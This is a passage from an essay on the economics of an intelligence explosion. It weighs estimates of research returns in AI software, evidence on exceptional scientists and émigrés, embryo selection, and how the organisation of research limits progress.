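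For four other fields, they had little more than an average rate of software progress over several years, which they combined with the growth in the number of people publishing on the subject and a broad initial guess about the likely values of r. Each estimate in effect rests on a single data point. The table uses the medians that Eth and Davidson report.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Measure of progress |
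|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Computing time for the same playing strength |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Computing power for training |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Experience needed for training |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Running time |
| Solvers for linear optimisation problems | 1.1 | Running time |

For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI notes that none of the five estimates is statistically distinguishable from 1, and gives the most weight to chess because it has the best data. Image recognition is closer to modern AI, but its estimate is based on the computing power needed to train a system, while the simplest version of the loop depends on the computing power needed to run one.

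Eth and Davidson also roughly estimate an r of 4 for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. They advise treating this estimate with especially great caution.

Eth and Davidson's overall best guess is 1 to 4, because the measurements of efficiency miss two sources of progress. Developers keep improving systems after the main round of training, such as by giving them tools, and new systems can do things the old ones could not have done with any amount of computing power. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop with a fixed stock of hardware, which leaves researchers less computing power for experiments.

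A later Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), breaks this judgement into steps, starting from the estimate for image recognition.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also make systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve systems after training | 4 |
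| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The last step assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its physical limits. Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They spread probability evenly over the logarithm of r, which makes the chance that r is above 1 about 58 percent.

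The r in this calculation is narrower than the one for chips because it covers only researchers' thinking, not the computing power used for experiments. Forethought writes it as r_cog = λα/β, where α is the contribution of that thinking and β is again 1−φ. The median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If researchers and computing power both doubled, r would be 0.6/0.25 = 2.4. Better software multiplies only the thinking, so the r that matters for the feedback loop is half that, or 1.2.

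The median is close to 1 because large, guessed adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out. It would be 0.6 without the doubling for greater capability and 2.8 without the two reductions for fixed hardware. The wide range is therefore more informative than the median, and it is compatible with both a loop that quickly dies away and one that accelerates sharply.

### Why the data are so poor

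Estimating r for AI requires deciding whose work counts as research. Published authors are easy to count, but the count misses engineers at companies that publish little. If the number of these engineers grew faster than the number of authors, the estimates of r are too high. The count also includes people who publish on AI without advancing it, and if the field's popularity attracts many of them, the estimates are too low.

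Ideas also move between fields. Language models depend on residual connections, which pass information around layers of a network and first became standard in image recognition. Counting all image researchers would include many who contributed nothing to language models, but counting none would miss some who did. Erdil and colleagues note that in a young field, a narrow count often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing, so the choice can change the estimate of r a lot. Bloom and colleagues had the same trouble with the price of light, and gave up on measuring r for it because they could not put together a series covering generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

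The most serious problem is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 20 percent a year, computing power for experiments by 60 percent, and the quality of software by 40 percent. Dividing 40 by 20 gives an r of 2. But if researchers and computing power contribute equally, their combined effort grows by 40 percent, so r is 1. In a loop with fixed hardware, only the number of researchers grows, and r falls to 0.5.

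In this example, the right answer is a quarter of the naive one. Davidson and Houlden's two reductions for hardware are milder, taking r from 4 to 1.7. If they had cut r to a quarter of its starting value, their median estimate would have been about 0.7 instead of 1.2. They defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most useful experiments are about as large as the training of a leading model, and that because those models have grown too, researchers can't run many more such experiments than before. Epoch AI is more cautious and suggests that faster hardware may be what lets people find better software, since the two have improved at similar rates. The historical record alone is unlikely to show how far thinking can replace computing power.

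Software quality is also hard to measure. OpenAI found that the efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI found that it doubled every nine. Using the 16-month figure with the same growth in researchers would lower the estimate of r from 1.4 to about 0.8. For language models, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that efficiency doubles every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of five to 14 months. That uncertainty alone could change r by almost a factor of three.

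These figures also leave out much of what makes a new model useful. They measure the computing power saved at a given level of performance, so they don't count the ability to do a task that no earlier model could do, however much computing power it used. Davidson and Houlden try to convert such gains into an equivalent number of extra copies of a model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling a model's effective computing power is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2, based mostly on the experiments.

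The choice of fields may also bias the results toward a high r, because people tend to compile progress data for fields that have made progress. In the general study, close to half of the algorithm classes had barely improved over several decades.

Data on whole economies have similar faults. Erdil and colleagues show how much estimates of total factor productivity can depend on the underlying figures. Chinese productivity grew by 3.6 percent a year between 1978 and 2004 according to official output data, but hardly at all according to another widely used series. The same research effort could therefore appear to have had a large effect or almost none, depending on which series is used.

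### Experiments that could narrow the range

Research effort and computing power have grown together, so statistics cannot easily separate their effects. A laboratory could separate them by randomly assigning different computing budgets to similar teams of AI researchers and comparing how much each team improved a standard model. If teams with a tenth of the computing power found almost as many improvements, a software feedback loop could make good progress on fixed hardware. Forethought now relies partly on interviews in which AI researchers guessed that their progress would be 40 percent slower with a tenth of the computing power.

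Another set of experiments could test whether improvements found in small models still work in large ones. If they do, machine researchers could run many small experiments and only a few large ones at the end. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. This gives some support to the idea, but predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding a new method that works there.

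Researchers could also separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data by training old and new algorithms on both old and new data, with the same computing power each time. If most of the gain came from the data, the growth in efficiency would be a poor measure of what machine researchers could achieve by improving algorithms.

Eth and Davidson also want AI companies to measure their software progress continuously and disclose the results to trusted outsiders. This would replace a single average growth rate with a detailed series like the one for Stockfish. Companies also have much better records of their own staff and computing power than outsiders do.

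These experiments would be expensive, because testing an improvement at the scale of a leading model means training a model of that size. They would also cover only modest changes in research effort. Economists developed the idea production function for workforces that grow by a few percent a year, and its exponents might be quite different if the number of researchers rose a thousandfold within a few years.

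## Whether exceptional ability counts for more than numbers

Bloom and colleagues count a scientist who earns three times a typical graduate's income as three researchers. If pay understates what the most able researchers contribute, a country could speed up discovery more by finding a few of them than by hiring thousands of others.

A country can hire more researchers of average ability or draw more of its most able people into research. Publication records and the migrations of scientists provide some evidence about the effects of both. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense needs researchers more capable than anyone now alive. Nobody has observed such researchers, and the evidence about outstanding people may not apply to them.

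### How unequal output is

Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, counted the papers and citations of American mathematicians who published at least once between 1978 and 2008. The most common number of papers was one, and the most common number of citations was zero. The highest totals were 801 papers and 31,962 citations.

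This inequality affects what a larger workforce can achieve. Suppose 100 of a country's 1,000 researchers make ten discoveries each per decade and the other 900 make one each, for a total of 1,900. If the country recruits another 1,000 people with the same mix of abilities, the total doubles. But if the most productive people were already in research, the recruits make only one discovery each, and the total rises by 53 percent.

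A small gap in ability can produce a large gap in output. If a discovery takes eight steps, from choosing a problem to checking the answer, someone who is 25 percent better at each step will produce about six times as much, because the advantages multiply.

Mathematics has an unusually good measure of early talent in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which gives high-school students six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics papers and 4.3 percent more citations later. A lead of 11 points (one standard deviation) therefore corresponds to about a third more papers and 60 percent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement best.

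The gaps were much larger for exceptional achievements. Gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from ten leading departments. That ratio depends on very few people, since only nine or ten contestants, about 0.2 percent, won the prize.

Success in the contest might also help a career directly. Agarwal and Gaule tested whether medals themselves help by comparing contestants just above and just below the medal thresholds, but they acknowledge that they cannot directly test whether the scores do. Olympiad problems also resemble mathematical research more than they resemble most other research. The connection looks weaker for inventors. Agarwal and Gaule cite a Finnish study in which scores on a visual and spatial IQ test correlated only weakly with becoming an inventor.

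### Talent that never reaches research

Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They produced 34 percent fewer papers and received 56 percent fewer citations. They were no more likely to work in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs, although some may have done valuable work that isn't recorded online. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if contestants from all countries had been as productive in mathematics as those from rich countries, the group would have written 10 percent more papers and received 17 percent more citations.

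These contestants had already overcome many obstacles by their late teens. Alex Bell and co-authors found larger gaps in their study of "lost Einsteins", talented American children who never become inventors. As Agarwal and Gaule report, children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely to become inventors as those born in Alabama. Parents and places may affect children's skills as well as their opportunities, so not all of this gap is necessarily wasted talent.

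The worldwide loss could be large. Rich countries have about 15 percent of the world's people but won 64 percent of the Olympiad gold medals. If everyone had the same chance of reaching that standard as people in rich countries, about four times as many would reach it. This estimate is crude because each country can send only six contestants, whatever its population.

If finding all this talent quadrupled the world's research effort, then with an r of 0.32, the figure for the American economy, technology would eventually be about 56 percent more advanced than otherwise. That would be an enormous benefit, but it would not permanently raise the rate of progress. The supply of talent would have to keep growing to sustain a feedback loop, and this source of growth would end once society had found all its neglected geniuses.

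### Whether credit matches contribution

Hanson returned to the subject of genius in his book *The Age of Em*, where he wrote that "most research progress does not come from a few geniuses" and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other tasks. These are the last two of his fifteen reasons for doubting that one small team could start an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2016), who reprints the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites are much less conclusive than his claims. Hanson cites nothing for the two claims about genius and intelligence.

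Unequal credit is compatible with Hanson's view, because science rewards whoever makes a discovery first. If one team would make a discovery in March and another would make it in June, the March team may get the prize and most of the citations, but its work advances science by only three months. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. Counting methods can exaggerate the inequality further. Borjas and Doran, for example, give every co-author full credit for a joint paper.

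Citations can also understate a contribution. Scientists stop citing a result once it is in the textbooks, and the founder of a field makes other people's papers possible. For some discoveries, nobody else was close to the same result. Physicists often say that general relativity might have taken decades longer without Einstein. Counts of papers and citations therefore don't show how much later the same discoveries would have come if the most productive scientists had done something else.

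Hanson's comparison of research with other tasks matters less for the feedback loop, because the loop does not require intelligence to be more useful in research than in other work. If intelligence helped equally everywhere, more intelligent minds would also improve the factories and suppliers that research depends on.

A better way to test how much outstanding scientists matter is to see what happens when many of them arrive or leave for reasons unrelated to the state of the field. The collapse of the Soviet Union and the Nazi dismissals of scientists both come close to this.

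### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

Soviet and American mathematicians had little contact for decades and specialised in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States, where about 29,000 mathematicians had been active. Between 1992 and 2008, these 336 published about 27 papers each, compared with 6.8 for the average American mathematician.

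Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose earlier work had overlapped with the Soviet specialities to those whose work had not. They estimate that complete overlap reduced a mathematician's output by 2.2 papers over 17 years, or about a third of the average. Among the quarter with the most overlap, the number of papers in the most-cited tenth fell by about a fifth. Those in this quarter who wrote papers with an émigré had no such decline, but they may have been more able to begin with.

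American mathematicians learned from the newcomers. The share of their citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled. A Soviet visitor helped Persi Diaconis of Harvard with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. But the number of university posts hardly changed, and many Americans moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing.

Borjas and Doran also estimated the effect on total output. From the Americans' earlier records, they predicted 9,482 papers a year for 1992 to 1999. The Americans published 8,875 and the émigrés 371, for a total of about 9,245. This shortfall is within the margin of error, but a gain of 371 papers would have been outside it, so the émigrés' work did not simply add to what the Americans would have written anyway. In a second calculation, which runs to 2008, they estimated that the influx raised the total by 284 papers a year, but the margin of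 error includes both zero and the émigrés' whole output of about 430. The evidence that the émigrés did not increase total output is therefore decent for the 1990s and weak for the longer period.

### Émigré chemists and American patents

The Nazi government passed a law in April 1933 that removed Jewish and politically suspect people from public employment, including university posts. The government dismissed 93 of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers in Germany and, after 1938, Austria. Twenty-six of them later worked in the United States.

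*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compared 60 classes of technology in which German Jewish émigré chemists held patents with 106 classes in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent more in the émigrés' classes. It stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's summary of the study, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

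The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. To allow for this, Moser and colleagues also used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when none of them could have been planning a career in America. That raised the estimate to 71 percent. It may have risen because antisemitism kept the émigrés out of some of the most promising fields. The chemical firm Du Pont, for example, rejected the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. But the estimated effect shrinks when the calculation allows each class to continue its earlier trend.

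The growth came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Americans already working in those fields did not become more productive. People who had invented something with an émigré became much more active, and so did their later collaborators.

The 26 émigrés are unlikely to have caused the whole 31 percent increase by themselves. If the patent classes they worked in had about as many patents as other classes, the increase amounts to tens of thousands of patents by 1970, while the émigrés themselves obtained 157. Moser and colleagues note that younger refugee chemists worked in the same fields, so the estimate probably includes the effect of a much larger group.

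### The scientists who stayed in Germany

Fabian Waldinger, who co-wrote the patent study, also examined how the dismissals affected German universities. The universities lost 13 to 18 percent of their scientists in 1933 and 1934, according to *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (小野塚 [Onozuka], 2012), a Japanese review of this work. Some departments lost more than half, while others in the same university lost nobody. The dismissed scientists had better records than average, and several had won Nobel Prizes.

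In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger compared physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts in badly affected departments with those in departments that lost few or no people. If outstanding scientists make the people around them more productive, output should have fallen among those left behind. He reports that the quality of professors' departments had no effect on their own productivity. Department quality mattered a great deal for doctoral students, who did not yet have contacts elsewhere.

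The damage to departments lasted much longer. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger compared the dismissals with the effects of Allied bombing. Losing a tenth of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower for decades. Losing a tenth of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Moser and colleagues attribute the lasting decline to weaker hiring afterwards. Able scientists apparently attract other able scientists, even if they do little to make colleagues in their department more productive.

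### Why the results differ

The studies' findings about established researchers are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. American mathematicians in the Soviet specialities published less, American chemists already in the émigrés' fields did not invent more, and German professors were unaffected when distinguished colleagues left. The gains and losses appeared among students, new entrants and close collaborators. Borjas and Doran also cite a study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues in which the co-authors of star scientists became much less productive after the star died.

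The effect on total output probably depended on whether the field could expand. Mathematicians competed for a nearly fixed number of university posts, while chemists could find work in industry, and the patent office doesn't limit how many patents it grants. The patent study also covers almost four decades, long enough for the émigrés' collaborators to train or inspire others.

These episodes moved people between countries or out of their jobs but created no additional talent. A mathematician who proves a theorem in Boston that he would otherwise have proved in Moscow adds to American mathematics but not to the world's. The episodes are better evidence about how outstanding scientists influence others than about how much faster the world would progress with more of them. They are some evidence against the idea that a few geniuses raise the output of everyone nearby, and they support the weaker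 claim that outstanding people influence who enters a field and what newcomers work on.

### Researchers abler than anyone alive

Olympiad contestants were all exceptional, but those with higher scores still tended to make more discoveries. Greater ability therefore still seemed to help near the top of the human range, which is slight evidence that it would also help beyond that range. How far beyond is unknown, and the contest cannot measure differences in ability above a perfect score.

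Abler researchers may also solve problems that a larger number of less able ones cannot. If a problem is too hard for every member of a group of mathematicians, adding more people of the same ability may not help. But a small rise in average ability greatly increases the number of people with exceptional ability. On a bell curve, about one person in 32,000 scores at least four standard deviations above the average. Making the population ten times as large would produce ten times as many people who score that high, while raising everyone's score by one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, would produce about 43 times as many.

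This calculation assumes that higher IQ scores reflect a real gain in the ability to make discoveries. That assumption may be wrong, because the Flynn effect raised average scores by more than 15 points in the twentieth century without producing 43 times as many obvious geniuses. The assumption would be safer if the gains came from a change in the brain rather than from familiarity with tests.

### Selecting embryos as a human feedback loop

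Genetic selection could in principle make such a change. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed it in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from. If a genetic test predicted intelligence, they could implant the embryo with the highest predicted score.

The possible gain depends on how much the predictions vary among one couple's embryos. Shulman and Bostrom assume a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. On average, the better of two random draws from a bell curve is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, or 4.2 points, and the best of ten is 1.54 standard deviations above it, or 11.5 points. The last column of the table shows how the number of people above today's one-in-32,000 level would change if every child were selected this way and the spread of scores stayed the same.

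| Embryos to choose from | Average gain in IQ points | Number of people above today's one-in-32,000 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 3 times as many |
| 10 | 11.5 | 19 times as many |
| 100 | 18.8 | 95 times as many |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 270 times as many |

Even if only one child in ten were selected from among ten embryos, the number of people at this level would nearly triple. Some of them would become geneticists and could improve the test and the laboratory methods for the next generation. This is the same loop that Good imagined for machines, but far slower.

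A child conceived today would start work as a researcher in the 2050s. Since research careers last about 40 years, it would take roughly 50 years for selected people to make up half the workforce, even if every child conceived from now on were selected. If each 30-year generation doubled what a given number of researchers could do, that would increase research effort by 2.3 percent a year, about half the rate at which American research effort has grown since the 1930s. With an r of 0.32, technology would grow only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster.

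The loop would accelerate only if each generation gained more than the previous one did. This looks difficult, because each tenfold increase in the number of embryos in the table adds fewer points than the last. Better predictions could help, but only until they captured all the genetic differences among a couple's embryos.

Shulman and Bostrom also discuss a way to avoid waiting for children to grow up between rounds of selection. Biologists would turn stem cells from a selected embryo into eggs and sperm, combine these with others to make new embryos, and select again. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten might add up to 65 points, though diminishing returns would make the true figure lower. An average child would then score higher than almost anyone now alive. Nobody has yet done this in humans, and although it would speed up selection, the children would still have to grow up before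 they could improve the method.

### Doubts about the predicted gains

The gains in the table require a much better genetic test than scientists had when they first checked such forecasts. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that choosing among ten embryos with the predictors then available would add about 2.5 IQ points, less than a quarter of the 11.5 in the table. If every child were selected this way, the number of people above the one-in-32,000 level would still roughly double, but the gain would make little difference to any one family.

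Karavani and colleagues also studied height, which is easier to predict than intelligence, in 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven of the families. Selecting embryos by genetic score can therefore raise the average for a trait while often missing the embryo that would have ranked highest.

A predictor also tends to work less well within families than across a population. Parents give their children a home and an education as well as genes, so some variants predict high scores partly because of the homes their carriers grew up in. These variants are much less useful for choosing between siblings, who share a home. Predictors based mainly on people of European descent are less accurate for everyone else. Even with a perfect test, many couples would have fewer than ten usable embryos, and not every embryo they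 implanted would lead to a birth.

Gains of 65 points are also uncertain because they assume that the effects of thousands of genetic variants keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed. Some variants that raise test scores may also harm health, and combinations of them might have effects nobody could predict from people alive today. Plant and animal breeders have pushed traits well beyond their original range, so very large changes can't be ruled out. But breeders could measure each generation before choosing the parents of the next, whereas repeated selection among embryos would rely on genetic predictions for several rounds before anyone could check the result.

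## How the organisation of research limits the gain

Even a researcher far abler than anyone alive would get most of their knowledge and equipment from other people. On 8 September 1998, Hanson wrote to Yudkowsky that people are vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of 100,000 years ago, if intelligence means how much they know and can do, and that much of this intelligence is "embodied in our social organization". In his view, the whole world economy improves together, rather than any single creature improving on its own.

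If Hanson is right, the value of an extra researcher depends on how people organise research. Some features lower λ, the effect of more simultaneous research, and others lower φ, the effect of existing technology on the search for more. A few lower only δ, the general productivity of research, or the number of researchers that a budget can pay for. These few slow a feedback loop but don't determine whether it accelerates, because r depends only on λ and φ.

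### Duplicated work and races to publish

Suppose a field has 100 equally promising projects, and each researcher picks one without knowing what the others have picked. On average, ten researchers cover between nine and ten different projects and twenty cover about 18, so doubling the workforce almost doubles the results. But 100 researchers cover 63 projects and 200 cover 87, a gain of only 37 percent. λ falls from about 0.93 between ten and twenty researchers to 0.45 between 100 and 200. An estimate of λ made while a field is uncrowded could therefore be much too high once the field has a hundred times as many researchers, unless their discoveries open up new projects fast enough.

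Duplication is hard to count because scientists often abandon a project when someone beats them to it. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, leave better records. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that keeps it hidden until around the time of publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive's dates to identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams independently finished the same structure. These races involved 3,279 of 67,297 projects. If one project in each race counts as the original, about 2.5 percent of all projects repeated work that another team had just done.

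In the example of randomly chosen projects, that much duplication would give a λ of about 0.98, so it cannot explain a value as low as 0.6, Davidson and Houlden's median for AI software. But the count leaves out teams that gave up early. Structural biology also has thousands of separate proteins to work on, and a field with only a few important open questions would probably have much more overlap.

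Competition also leads scientists to rush. In Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025), proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race between teams than proteins at the 10th. Their structures were finished more than two months sooner and were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The drop in quality was smaller among federally funded groups whose job was to map a wide range of proteins, which suggests that competition caused at least part of it.

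Other scientists later improved many of the poor structures, usually by doing an entirely new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. That would pay for 19,000 to 55,000 structures, compared with a little over 150,000 in the whole archive. Rushing therefore seems to waste more effort than exact duplication does. It also lowers λ, because each new rival gives the other teams a reason to work less carefully.

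### Longer training and larger teams

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that research gets harder partly because researchers have more to learn before they can add anything new. (He is not the Charles Jones of the growth models.) Researchers can study for longer, or learn a narrower subject and rely on colleagues for the rest. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

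Jones tested the idea on American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technology categories. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and solo inventors became less likely to switch fields. Fields with more accumulated knowledge had larger teams and narrower specialists, but their inventors did not start later. Jones's explanation is that few people would choose a career that took many more years of study for the same income, so inventors in these fields specialise instead.

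This burden lowers φ because it comes from the knowledge already found, not from the number of people now doing research. Jones writes that it affects growth in much the same way as running out of easy ideas. But longer training alone can explain little of the decline in research productivity. If training lengthens by 0.66 years per decade, a 40-year career would lose less than seven years in a century, or about a sixth of its length. That loss is far smaller than the decline Bloom and colleagues found in the American economy, where research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

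Specialisation might explain more. If each inventor spends as much time on a patent as before, a 35 percent increase in team size reduces patents per inventor by about 1.2 percent a year. That is about a quarter of the yearly fall in research productivity across the economy, although patents are a poor measure of technological progress.

Larger teams may also do better work. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) reports that social scientists wrote 17.5 percent of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5 percent in 2000. Most social scientists don't need costly equipment, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for the increase. Across 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents, Wuchty and colleagues found that other researchers cited work by teams more often than work by individuals, and that the gap had grown. Citations may exaggerate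 the advantage, because a paper with more authors has more people to publicise it.

The blog post *against the burden of knowledge* suggests that research productivity might fall for other reasons, such as scientific institutions wasting the extra money or growing barriers to turning ideas into products. Jones's findings on teams and specialisation are harder to explain in these ways, but a crowded job market could also delay people's first inventions.

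### Crowded fields and eminent scientists

As a field grows, its members can read a smaller share of what it publishes. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that overloaded readers then fall back on papers they already know, which makes it harder for new ideas to gain a following. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. The list of the 50 most-cited papers also changed much less from year to year in large fields.

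Chu and Evans also measured disruption, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the earlier work it drew on. The last column of the table shows their percentages multiplied by the number of papers.

| Papers published in the field per year | Share in the most disruptive 5 percent of all papers | Number of such papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
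| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The share of papers that are highly disruptive falls steeply as the number of papers grows, but a hundred times as many papers still come with about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If the number of papers is proportional to research effort, and highly disruptive papers are a good measure of progress, λ is about 0.4 over the whole range and 0.2 between 10,000 and 100,000 papers. The result depends on the cut-off for disruption. If every paper with a disruption score above zero counts, the number of disruptive papers rises 27-fold over the full range and λ is about 0.7.

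Large fields also tend to be old. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, consider the possibility that young fields explore many approaches, then settle on a fruitful one and grow because of it. In that case, the problem would have more to do with φ than with λ. But they found that size had an effect beyond that of time, and that experienced scholars cited the famous papers more often in years when their field published more. Both results point to size as the cause, although Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out others.

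Eminent scientists can also keep newcomers out of their subfields. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the subfields of 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. Afterwards, their collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in those subfields than in comparable ones, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Most of the additional work came from people new to the subfield, and it included about 38 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent.

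These scientists rarely had direct power to block anyone. In the five years before they died, only three sat on the panels that judge grants for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think newcomers did not want to challenge a leading figure. Papers by outsiders rose by 13 percent after the deaths of the more-cited half of the stars, and by 4 percent, which is within the margin of error, after the deaths of the less-cited half.

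The newcomers left other work to enter these subfields, so science as a whole gained less than 8.6 percent, and perhaps nothing. Their deference to eminent scientists lowers δ because it directs people away from useful work. This deference would lower λ only if it grew stronger as fields got larger.

### When funding raises wages

Most research spending pays salaries, and the supply of trained scientists cannot grow quickly. Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) found that American government funding raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Standard estimates of what the funding achieved may therefore be 30 to 50 percent too high. The funding also makes scientists more expensive for private firms, which might then hire fewer.

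This effect reduces the research effort that a budget buys, but not λ or φ. It can still distort estimates of r. Bloom and colleagues used average graduate income, so if scientists' pay rose faster than that, they overestimated the growth in research effort and underestimated r.

Public research can be a good investment even if researchers' wages rise. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) finds that American government spending on civilian research raised business productivity in the long run, with implied returns of 140 to 210 percent. Over a few decades, higher pay can also attract more students into science.

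### The cost of communication

Billy Brown, who took part in the 1998 exchange on the Extropians list, proposed a rough formula that December:

progress per unit of time = (R · P · I) / (T · C)

R is the resources available to each researcher, P is the number of researchers and I is their average intelligence. T is the level of technology, and C is the time and effort it takes researchers to communicate. Brown argued that better technology raises R and lowers C, so progress makes further progress easier.

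Hanson objected that Brown assumed progress comes mainly from researchers. He also thought Brown must have meant T to be the inverse of technological sophistication. But Brown may have put T in the denominator because he expected later problems to be harder, while Hanson was thinking of how technology helps further progress. The exponent φ covers both effects.

If C is fixed, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and λ is 1. But C may increase with the number of people who have to stay in touch. If C doubles when P doubles, the extra researchers add no progress.

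A group of n people has n(n−1)/2 possible channels of communication, one for each pair. Ten people have 45 channels, and 80 people have 3,160. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that on each of their channels. The table compares a group in which everyone talks to everyone with one divided into teams of ten, where people talk only to their own team, except that the team leaders also talk to each other.

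| People | Channels without teams | Hours left for research | Channels with teams | Hours left for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 355 | 45 | 355 |
| 20 | 190 | 610 | 91 | 709 |
| 40 | 780 | 820 | 186 | 1,414 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 40 | 388 | 2,812 |

Without teams, total research time peaks at around 40 people, and at 80 people talking takes up almost all of their time. If people are organised into teams, eight times as many do 7.9 times as much research. A group of 800 would need another layer of managers, because 80 team leaders could not all talk to each other, but the average person would still have about 35 hours a week for research.

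The division only works if the teams need little from one another. Teams that map different proteins can mostly work alone, but people trying to prove one difficult theorem may all need the same insight. Teams that rarely talk can also repeat each other's work or miss useful connections between their results, which may offset part of the gain from communicating less. Communication overhead lowers λ, but how much depends on how well the work can be divided.

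### What larger groups do better

Larger groups also have more ideas to combine. If each of 80 people has a different idea, there are 3,160 possible pairs of ideas. The number of pairs grows by the same formula as the burden of communication, and if many of the pairs were useful, λ could be above 1.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls a connected population a collective brain. In his model, learners copy the most skilled person they can find. Most end up slightly worse than their teacher, but a few end up better. If one learner in 200 surpasses the teacher, a group of 100 learners has a 39 percent chance of producing at least one who does, and a group of 1,000 has a 99 percent chance. A small, isolated group can therefore lose skills over generations, which is how Henrich explained the simple tools of Tasmania, one of Kremer's five regions. Krist Vaesen and other critics replied that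 population size predicts the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools poorly, and that the environment often predicts it better.

Cities provide more recent evidence. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Luis Bettencourt, who studies cities, described them as a division of knowledge, in which people learn different things and come to depend on each other. In 2007, Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues estimated that the number of patents in American metropolitan areas rises with population to the power of about 1.27. A city twice as large would have about 2.4 times as many patents, or about 21 percent more per person.

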